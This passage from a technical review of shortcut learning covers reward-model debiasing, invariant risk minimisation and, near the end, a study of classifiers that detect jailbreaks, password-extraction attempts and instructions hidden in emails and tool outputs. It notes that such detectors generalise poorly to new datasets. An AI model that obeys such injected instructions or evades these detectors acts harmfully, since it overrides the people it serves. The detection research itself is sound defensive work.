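A lower score means the prompt is easier to reconstruct. The four answers differ in style but share a prompt, so a decoder that must work for all of them should learn to ignore style. The researchers prove that with enough data, the decoder almost entirely ignores style, provided style is independent of the prompt. This assumption often fails for real prompts, since a request for a recipe, unlike a request for a story, tends to get a list.

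The decoder largely learned to ignore style. The researchers rewrote 300 chosen answers to be longer or more flattering, and the original scored higher 87.7% of the time. A decoder trained on a single answer to each of 80,000 prompts reached 83.3%, so variety among the answers helped more than variety among the prompts.

However, the answer people preferred got the higher score in only 48.7% of pairs, slightly below chance. Lu and colleagues present this as an advantage, because it means the score adds information that the preference labels lack. But it also means the score doesn't measure quality. Correct and incorrect solutions to the same equation both reveal what the equation was, and the figure for mathematics was 47%. An answer that only restated the question would presumably score well. The researchers acknowledge that the score may reward answers that are on topic but false.

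They use the score to change the loss on each pair:

−ln σ((r⁺ − r⁻) + k(s⁺ − s⁻))

Here r⁺ and s⁺ are the reward and score of the chosen answer, and r⁻ and s⁻ are those of the rejected one. A higher score means a worse fit to the prompt. The added term makes the loss smaller when the chosen answer has the higher score and larger when it has the lower one, so the model learns more from pairs in which the chosen answer fits the prompt better than the rejected one.

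For the larger model, k was 64,000, so even a difference of 0.0002 between the scores raises or lowers the margin by about 13. Depending on the direction, the pair either has practically no effect on training or has nearly its full effect however well the model already ranks it. With k this large, the method seems to work mainly by selecting which human preferences to learn from. That would explain how a score that can't predict preferences could still improve a reward model.

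Refusals are an exception that the researchers had to handle separately. When someone asks for help with a crime, a good answer declines, and the request may be hard to reconstruct from it. They therefore turn the extra term off whenever the chosen answer's score exceeds the rejected one's by more than 0.005, which happened in about 7% of the training pairs. Performance on safety still fell, as the results on RewardBench show:

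| Gemma-2-9B | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.4% | 63.4% | 89.7% | 82.9% | 83.22% |
| RRM | 97.2% | 68.0% | 81.0% | 91.4% | 85.93% |
| With the reconstruction score | 94.7% | 68.9% | 88.2% | 89.9% | 86.83% |

RRM is an earlier method that adds training pairs containing answers to other prompts. Lu and colleagues treat it as a way to weaken spurious cues. Their own method beat it by 0.9 points at this size, but with the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma, RRM led 75.5% to 74.5%. They had to adapt RRM to their training set-up, which may have affected its results.

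The new method changed what the reward model responds to. In a test comparing longer and shorter versions of the same answers, where 50% would show indifference to length, ordinary training scored 24.6% and the new method scored 48.0%. When one version drifted off topic, the ordinary reward model preferred the on-topic version 50.0% of the time and the new one 64.2%. The effect on selected answers was small. Choosing the best of eight raised the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 from 48.3% to 49.9%.

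The score is therefore a proxy, like length. An on-topic answer is closer to what people want than a long one, but it can still be wrong, and sometimes the model should decline to answer.

### Combining edits that matter with ties

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces CROME, a method that uses both suppression and promotion, and also tests it without the suppression. A language model first lists five qualities that a good answer to a given question should have, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then edits answers one quality at a time, improving a rejected answer or worsening a chosen one. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. These are label-changing counterfactual edits.

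The edits also change things they shouldn't. Making an explanation clearer usually makes it longer, so the improved versions are longer on average, and the reward model could learn from them to reward length. Srivastava and colleagues counter this by pairing the same two answers with an unrelated question. Neither version now answers the question, so they label the pair a tie. The loss on a tie is

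−½ [ln σ(d) + ln σ(−d)]

where d is the difference between the two rewards. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the rewards are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. (The formula printed in the paper gives this term the opposite sign, which would encourage differences.) The designer doesn't need to know that length was the problem, because anything that differs between the two answers is irrelevant to the new question.

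These ties do not stop a reward model from favouring the longer of two relevant answers. A model that multiplied relevance by length would do this while still giving two irrelevant answers the same low reward. Srivastava and colleagues themselves describe the lesson of these ties as rewarding bullet points only when the content is relevant. Another of their methods creates ties between on-topic answers by having a language model rewrite the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping its original style. This addresses the problem more directly, but depends on the language model being able to do such a rewrite.

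The following results are for Gemma-2-9B, trained to compare two answers directly. reWordBench applies changes such as paraphrasing or irrelevant comments to RewardBench.

| Training | Data like the training set | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| CROME | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

CROME improved most on the data that differed most from its training set, and lost about half a point on familiar data. On RewardBench, its scores from three training runs differed by about a tenth of a point.

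In the ablation, the researchers trained one version on the quality edits alone and four others that added different kinds of tie. All four did better than the version without ties. Ties with unrelated questions gave the best result on RewardBench, and on-topic ties gave the best result on reWordBench, as expected if they close the gap left by the others. Promoting the intended features was therefore not enough here, at least when the edits that promoted them also introduced shortcuts. The ablation didn't include a version with ties and no quality edits, so it can't show how well suppression works alone. RRM doesn't cleanly test this either because, as Srivastava and colleagues point out, it also teaches relevance by ranking an answer to the prompt above an answer to a different prompt.

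Part of CROME's gain comes from the language model that does the editing. The main results used Gemini 2.0 Flash. With the weaker Gemma-3-27B, CROME's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6 on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. Unlike a length penalty, the quality edits depend on the editing model's knowledge of what makes an answer good.

CROME and the reconstruction score seem comparable because both papers trained Gemma-2 reward models with the pairwise loss and compared them with RRM. The table gives the plain average of the four RewardBench categories.

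| | Ordinary training | RRM | Paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, 9B | 83.1% | 84.4% | 85.4% |
| Srivastava and colleagues, 9B | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Lu and colleagues, 2B | 75.5% | 75.5% | 76.6% |
| Srivastava and colleagues, 2B | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

CROME's improvements are larger, but it started from lower scores, and with the 9B model both methods reach about the same final score. The training data also differed, so these results don't show that combining the two approaches works better than the reconstruction score.

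RewardBench is also a fixed set of answers, so it can't rule out substitution. CROME has some evidence from policies too. When it selected the best of 32 answers to harmful prompts, 39.4% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 42.1% for an ordinary reward model, and refusals of harmless prompts were about the same. According to Lamparth and colleagues' survey, a later version trained a policy whose length-adjusted win rate rose from 52.4% to 59.9%, with slightly shorter answers. The survey still lists CROME among the twelve uncertified methods, because the only other behaviours measured in its policies were length and refusals. None of the 30 works measured whether a policy had become more confident, the change that accompanied the loss of accuracy in Lamparth and colleagues' own experiment.

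## When does each approach generalise to new inputs?

Training a policy changes the answers that its reward model has to score. A bird classifier doesn't affect which pictures it receives, but they can still differ from its training data in several ways. Suppressing shortcuts helps with some of these differences and promoting the intended features helps with others, so anyone who calls a classifier robust should specify which differences they mean.

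### Five kinds of change

For a classifier trained on Waterbirds, the possibilities are roughly these:

| What changes | Example | Suppressing the background | Promoting the bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shortcut's correlation with the label | Most waterbirds are now in forests | Works if the designer identified the shortcut and the network learned the bird | Works if the bird comes to outweigh the background |
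| The shortcut disappears | Birds on plain grey | Adds little if the network already recognises birds | Needed if the network never learned to recognise them |
| A new shortcut appears | Wet car parks that look like lakes | Works only if it extends to cues the designer didn't list | Works if the bird outweighs the new cue |
| The intended feature looks different | Drawings, or unfamiliar species | No direct help | Works if training covered enough variety |
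| The intended feature's relation to the label | Experts reclassify puffins as landbirds | No help | No help, and can do harm |

Suppressing a shortcut works best when only its correlation with the label changes. A classifier that ignores the background makes the same mistakes on gulls whether they are at sea or in a forest. Promoting the intended feature usually leaves the background some weight, so its success depends on whether that feature outweighs the remaining shortcuts.

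If the shortcut is absent from new inputs, performance depends on what else the network has learned. Kirichenko and colleagues' network had learned to recognise the birds and did well when the backgrounds were grey, whereas Boland and colleagues' network, trained on noisy X-rays, failed on clean ones.

A network hasn't learned to rely on a cue that never occurred in training, but the cue still does harm if it resembles one the network uses or if it hides the object. Often, though, a shortcut that seems new to the designer was already in the training data. Alavi found that suppressing only the known shortcuts can then make the model less robust. Training the model to use the intended features doesn't require anyone to identify the new cue, which is its main advantage here.

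Ignoring the background doesn't help a network recognise a grebe if it has only seen gulls and pelicans. Training that teaches it more about birds might help. But training a model to use intended features can also narrow what it learns. Joshi and He found that training on examples edited in only one way taught a model to neglect the other words that mattered.

If the meaning of the label changes, even a classifier that learned the old rule perfectly will make mistakes, because it still applies that rule. For example, if the bird predicts the label correctly 70% of the time instead of 90%, the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the bird also falls to 70%. The designer then needs new labels, and refitting the last layer on them may be enough if the representation still contains the information the new rule requires. A designer who has removed the background from the representation can't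 easily switch to classifying by habitat.

### Why the training data can't identify the stable feature

All of this supposes that somebody knows which feature is which. Alavi's proof about the bird and the background concerned two possible meanings of the label. A related problem remains even if everyone agrees on what the label means, because the data may not reveal which feature will stay reliable. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example with a label and two yes-or-no features, X₁ and X₂. Half the data come from one place and half from another, but nobody recorded which examples came from where. In the combined data, the features point to the right label this often:

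| | X₂ right | X₂ wrong |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ right | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| X₁ wrong | 21.25% | 3.75% |

X₁ predicts the label correctly 75% of the time and X₂ 85% of the time. Two causal stories produce exactly these numbers. In story A, X₁ determines the label, apart from some noise, and the label influences X₂ by an amount that varies by place. In story B, X₁ and X₂ swap roles.

| | First place | Second place |
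|---|---|---|
| Story A: X₁ right | 75% | 75% |
| Story A: X₂ right | 80% | 90% |
| Story B: X₁ right | 80% | 70% |
| Story B: X₂ right | 85% | 85% |

A classifier for a third place should use X₁ if story A is true and X₂ if story B is true. The combined data cannot show which story is true, however much there is, because both stories give every combination of features and label the same probability. If the data recorded where each example came from, counting the combinations in each place would be enough to distinguish the stories.

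Lin and colleagues proved that, as in the example, some other division into stable and unstable features generates the same data whenever the unstable features are related to the label. A method that uses only inputs and labels must therefore rely on a built-in assumption to choose between the divisions.

Experiments on two sets of coloured digits exposed these assumptions. Shape was the stable feature in one and colour in the other. In the test data, the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

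| Method | Knows the environments | Accuracy, shape stable | Accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL, like other methods that guess the shortcut labels, assumes that an ordinarily trained network relies on the shortcut. This assumption holds for the first set, where the network prefers the unstable colour, but not for the second, where the network should keep using the colour it prefers. LfF, which gives extra weight to examples that a deliberately biased network gets wrong, did badly on the first set. The assumption is often reasonable, but a benchmark where the easy feature is the shortcut doesn't test it.

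The missing information need not be a full list of environments. Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, uses extra data recorded with each example, such as the date or location, to divide the examples into environments. It then penalises features whose relation to the label differs between them. Two conditions have to hold. Once the stable features X_v are known, the extra data Z must say nothing more about the label Y, however the method divides them:

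H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v)

Here H is the remaining uncertainty about the label and ρ is the rule that divides the examples. Every unstable feature must also have some division of the examples under which its relation to the label varies. If a shortcut is equally reliable at every date and location, the method can't distinguish it from an intended feature.

A land-cover task illustrates the first condition. The classifier was trained on satellite data from outside Africa and tested on land in Africa. Ordinary training scored 58.3%, ZIN with climate data 62.5%, and ZIN with latitude and longitude 66.1%. The researchers attribute the lower ZIN score with climate data to the fact that climate itself helps to predict whether land is grass or forest, which breaks the condition. In another task, recognising smiles in celebrity photographs, gender was the shortcut. ZIN's worst-case accuracy rose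 from 47.6% with one recorded attribute to 67.3% with seven, while invariant risk minimisation with the actual gender labels reached 75.0%.

### A guarantee when only the correlation changes

A designer who does have shortcut labels can get a guarantee. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2022) gives a simpler version, for one shortcut, of Zheng and Makar's result on choosing among many labels. The aim is a risk-invariant predictor, whose expected loss stays the same across a stated family of distributions.

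The family contains every distribution that differs from the training data only in how the shortcut depends on the label. If x is the picture, y the label, v the shortcut's value and x* the part of the picture that reflects the label, each member has the form

P(x | x*, v) · P(x* | y) · P(y) · P_t(v | y)

Only the last factor varies, but it can vary without limit, so the guarantee covers a place where every waterbird is in a forest, and even one where all birds of both kinds are. In the second case the shortcut in a sense disappears, because the background no longer carries any information. A plain grey background is outside the family, since v never took that value in training. Drawings are also outside it because they would change how the picture depends on the bird, as is a new definition of "waterbird", which would change P(x* | y). Even a change in the overall share of waterbirds falls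 outside the family, although a designer can often correct for that separately.

As in Zheng and Makar's result, the best possible predictor is risk-invariant once weighting has made the shortcut and the label unrelated. Weighting would therefore be enough with unlimited data, but in real datasets a few rare pictures get very large weights, and the trained model depends heavily on them.

Makar and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the difference between the network's representations of pictures with different shortcut values. The measure, called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is the largest gap that any function from a chosen class can find between the two groups' averages. They proved that the smaller this gap is on balanced data, the less the loss can rise when the correlation changes:

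loss on any member of the family < loss on balanced data + 2τ

where τ is an upper limit on the MMD. This assumes that the representation determines the label.

The penalty needs the weights too. Suppose 90% of birds on water are waterbirds and 90% of birds on land are landbirds. A perfect detector that outputs 1 for waterbirds and 0 for landbirds then averages 0.9 on water and 0.1 on land. An unweighted penalty penalises this 0.8 gap as if it came from reliance on the background, which pushes the network to recognise birds less well. After weighting, the two averages are equal and the penalty for a perfect detector is zero.

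The researchers tested this on chest X-rays, with sex as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. They removed healthy women from the training data until most of the remaining women had pneumonia and most men did not. Scores are the chance that the model ranks a sick patient above a healthy one.

| Training | Sex predicts pneumonia, as in training | Sex unrelated to pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.62 |
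| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

A risk-invariant predictor would have the same score in both columns. The full method's score still fell by 0.10, so it probably still used sex to some extent, but it did better than the other methods where the shortcut failed. On bird pictures with no correlation between bird and background, ordinary training was already robust, but the penalty still improved accuracy because it narrowed down what the network had to learn.

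### Learning from several environments

Shortcut labels require the designer to know the shortcut. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), proposed in 2019, requires only data from several environments. The IRMv1 penalty is a practical approximation to it. The idea is to find a representation for which one and the same readout is the best possible in every environment:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘φ), where w is also the best readout of φ in each environment *e*

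Here φ is the representation, w the readout and Rₑ the expected loss in environment *e*. This objective suppresses shortcuts without needing a list of them. It requires the model to discard any feature whose relation to the label varies across environments, and it treats the remaining features as intended.

Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, repeats a small regression example from the original IRM paper. The environment sets a noise level *e*, and the data arise in three steps:

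X₁ = noise with variance e²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance e²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

X₁ is a cause of the target Y, and X₂ is an effect of it. Ordinary regression on both gives X₁ a weight of 1/(e² + 1) and X₂ a weight of e²/(e² + 1):

| *e* | Weight on X₁ | Weight on X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Regression on X₁ alone gives a weight of 1 at every noise level, so it is the invariant solution.

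The invariant solution isn't always more accurate. The weights learned at *e* = 3 have a mean squared error of 0.82 when applied at *e* = 1, while the invariant solution has an error of 1. At *e* = 0.5 the invariant solution is better, with an error of 0.25 against 0.81. If X₂ instead reversed its relation to Y, the *e* = 3 weights would have an error of 7.66 at *e* = 1, against 1 for the invariant solution. IRM protects against large changes in the shortcut but is less accurate when the changes are small.

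### Too few environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) can also fail to protect a model in new environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski analysed it in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), two years before they found that features from ordinary training often suffice for new domains. In their model, each feature averages +m for one label and −m for the other. The value of m is the same in every environment for intended features but can change between environments for shortcuts.

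For linear representations, they proved that IRM's best solution ignores the shortcuts only if there are more environments than shortcut dimensions. The condition is

E > dₑ

where E is the number of environments and dₑ the number of dimensions in which the shortcuts can vary. With fewer environments, as long as their shortcut averages are linearly independent, some solution satisfies IRM's constraint, uses the shortcuts, and has a lower training loss than the classifier that ignores them. IRM then prefers the wrong one.

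A made-up case with two shortcuts and two environments shows how this happens. For a feature with average ±m and variance v, the best readout weight is 2m/v. Let the background and the watermark both have variance 1, with these averages:

| | Background | Watermark | Sum of the two | Best weight on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Environment 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
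| Environment 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Each shortcut varies between the first two environments, but their sum doesn't, so the sum looks like an invariant feature. It does vary in environment 3, and no other combination of the two shortcuts is invariant across all three.

The sum of the shortcuts can even predict the label better than the intended feature does. If the bird feature averages ±2 with variance 1, a classifier that uses only the bird misclassifies 2.3% of pictures, compared with 0.23% for one that uses only the sum. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that such shortcut-only solutions exist in general when the combined shortcut is a stronger cue than the intended features. In a place where both shortcuts indicated the wrong label, the classifier that uses only the sum would get almost every picture wrong.

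For deep networks the news is worse. A flexible network can satisfy the IRM penalty almost perfectly and match the ideal classifier on nearly all the training data, yet behave like an ordinarily trained classifier in any environment that is different enough. The share of training data on which it departs from the ideal classifier is at most

exp(−dₑ · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8)

where ε, which is greater than 1, sets how large a region around the training data the network treats as familiar. With 100 shortcut dimensions and ε = 2, that is about four examples in a million, far too few to notice. If the shortcuts' relation to the label then reverses strongly enough, the error rate can exceed 97%. The theorem proves that such a network exists and that the IRM penalty hardly distinguishes it from a good one. It doesn't prove that gradient descent would find it.

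The approximation used in practice can also make IRM fail. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) studied data with one stable and one unstable yes-or-no feature. In principle, any two different environments are enough to identify the stable feature, but the practical versions of IRM also accept some classifiers that the exact condition would reject. According to *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022), this can cause failure with a squared loss when the stable feature mispredicts the label in fewer than 14.6% of examples, even with unlimited environments. ColoredMNIST falls outside that range because shape mispredicts the label 25% of the time.

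The ambiguity remains even when the features are ready-made, such as columns in a table. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives examples in which two environments aren't enough to tell whether one feature is stable by itself or only a pair of features is. Adding a third environment shows that the single feature is stable in one example but only the pair is in another, so always preferring the smaller set would have been wrong in the second. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) finds that the direct causes of the label are the smallest stable set only if the environments meet two separate conditions. Adding other features to the causes keeps the set stable, as long as none of them is an effect of the label.

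Lopez-Paz, who helped propose IRM, now describes the evidence that it beats ordinary training as limited and treats the choice of environments as an unsolved problem. Both judgements seem fair. The penalties that failed on poorly learned features belonged to the same family as IRM, so even well-chosen environments don't guarantee that the network has learned the feature the penalty should keep.

### More environments, or more different ones?

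The requirement of more environments than shortcut dimensions is hard to meet. A hospital dataset might come from five sites, and the scanners, staff and patients at those sites can differ in hundreds of ways. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, showed that a different method can manage with far fewer. It works in rounds:

1. Divide the environments into small groups, and take one group per round.
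2. Find the largest set of feature combinations that, for each label, vary in the same way in every environment of that group.
3. Discard everything else, and pass what remains to the next round.

A mixture of shortcuts might look stable in one group of environments by chance, but is unlikely to in the next. Each round removes a constant fraction of the shortcut dimensions, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of dₑ, the number of shortcut dimensions. If each round removed half, 1,000 dimensions would take about ten rounds. Chen and colleagues proved that ordinary training and IRM can fail on the same data whenever E, the number of environments, is at most dₑ.

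The saving depends on stronger assumptions. The way the shortcuts vary must differ randomly between environments, and each environment must supply unlimited data. The intended feature must also have the same distribution within each class in every environment. IRM allows one hospital to see more severe cases than another, as long as the same signs indicate the same disease in both, but feature matching would discard a sign whose distribution among sick patients differed between the hospitals.

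How much the environments differ can matter more than how many there are. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, proved for a linear model that if the shortcut's relation to the label is the same in every environment, no amount of data can identify the intended features. Once the environments do expose every shortcut direction, the number of examples needed from each falls with the number of environments and with the square of their diversity:

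n ∝ k(d − k) / (E·γ²)

Here d is the total number of dimensions, k is the number that belong to the intended features, and γ is how much the shortcut's behaviour varies between environments. Doubling γ reduces the data needed by as much as quadrupling E does.

Their benchmark results are less tidy than the theory. Worst-group accuracy was:

| Dataset | Ordinary, low diversity | IRM, low diversity | Ordinary, high diversity | IRM, high diversity |
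|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 54% | 61% | 76% | 84% |
| CelebA | 76% | 82% | 89% | 90% |
| Waterbirds | 68% | 74% | 84% | 86% |

On the faces and birds, high-diversity data improved ordinary training's results more than switching to IRM did. But high diversity there meant removing the correlation that the environments shared, which weakens the shortcut for any method. On the digits, the low-diversity environments didn't differ at all. IRM still led by seven points, which can't have come from comparing environments, so some of its benefit must have another source.

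Zhou and colleagues also argue that identifying the intended features can be possible in principle but still take too long. Their proof depends on an unproven assumption about a related search problem. In simulations, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as trying every subset of features.

### Leaving out whole datasets

Most of these results concern artificial data or changes that the researchers designed. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tests a classifier on data from naturally different sources. The task is to detect malicious prompts to a language model, including requests for harmful content, attempts to persuade the model to ignore its safety training, and instructions hidden in an email or document that an AI agent reads. Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total. The classifier was a logistic regression on the internal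 activations of Llama-3.1-8B.

The usual test holds back some prompts from each dataset. Fomin instead left out one dataset at a time, trained on the rest, and tested on the one left out. The chance of ranking a malicious prompt above a harmless one fell from 0.996 to 0.912. For three other language models, it fell by between 8.0 and 15.4 points or a little more, with the smallest model losing the most (16.5). A larger Llama with 70 billion parameters scored 0.910, no better than the small one. Accuracy on individual datasets fell by very different amounts:

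| Dataset | Tested on held-back prompts | Tested with the whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (mixed) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (mixed) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (ordinary emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (mixed) | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset (mixed) | 80.2% | 77.7% |

A likely cause of the lost accuracy is that the classifier relies on dataset identity. Several of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier that recognises Enron emails can label them by their format alone. A separate classifier correctly identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. But this can't be the whole explanation, since accuracy also fell on the mixed datasets.

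To find features that depend on particular datasets, Fomin broke the activations down into sparse features and compared each feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight when a dataset was missing. A feature's retention is the lowest of these ratios:

r = minimum over datasets *i* of (weight without dataset *i*) / (weight with all datasets)

A feature whose weight drops from 2.0 to 0.3 when the Enron emails are missing has a retention of at most 0.15. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5, and Fomin calls these shortcuts. The share counted as shortcuts ranges from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

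| Average | Features that keep their weight | Features that lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Consistency across malicious datasets (1 = equally common in all) | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Information about the label | 0.048 | 0.020 |
| Gap between malicious and harmless prompts, in standard deviations | 0.48 | 0.31 |

Only the difference in retention is true by definition. Features that kept their weight were also more evenly spread across the malicious datasets and better at separating malicious prompts from harmless ones. But six of the 14 shortcuts were at least 1.5 times as common in malicious prompts as in harmless ones, so a simple check of that ratio would have missed them.

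A feature can have low retention without being a shortcut. If only one dataset contains instructions hidden in a software tool's output, a feature that detects them will lose its weight when that dataset is missing, even though a designer would want the model to use it.

Suppression did little here. Removing the 14 shortcuts changed the average score on the mixed datasets by only 0.1 points because the classifier relied on other features instead, so Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts caused the fall. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset lowered overall accuracy by 1.75 points. It raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one set of email attacks and lowered it by 34.4 points on a set of attacks through software tools. Removing random directions had almost no effect, so the directions that identify datasets evidently also help to identify attacks. The best of seven fixes,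 which included adversarial training and several ways of reweighting the data, gained 0.7 points. None of the seven gave the classifier new information about what makes a prompt malicious, so the study doesn't show whether promotion would have done better.

Another test relevant to the intended feature left out a whole category of attack instead of one dataset. Compared with leaving out single datasets, this lowered accuracy on plainly harmful requests from 71.1% to 44.6%, but lowered accuracy on the other two categories by only about one point. A plain request for something illegal contains no trick, so a classifier trained mostly on tricks has learned little that would help detect it. LlamaGuard, a detector built for harmful conversations, caught 97.4% of such requests, while Fomin's classifier caught 63.9% at the same rate of false alarms. LlamaGuard caught 27.4% of instructions hidden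 in documents and emails, and Fomin's classifier caught 60.4%.
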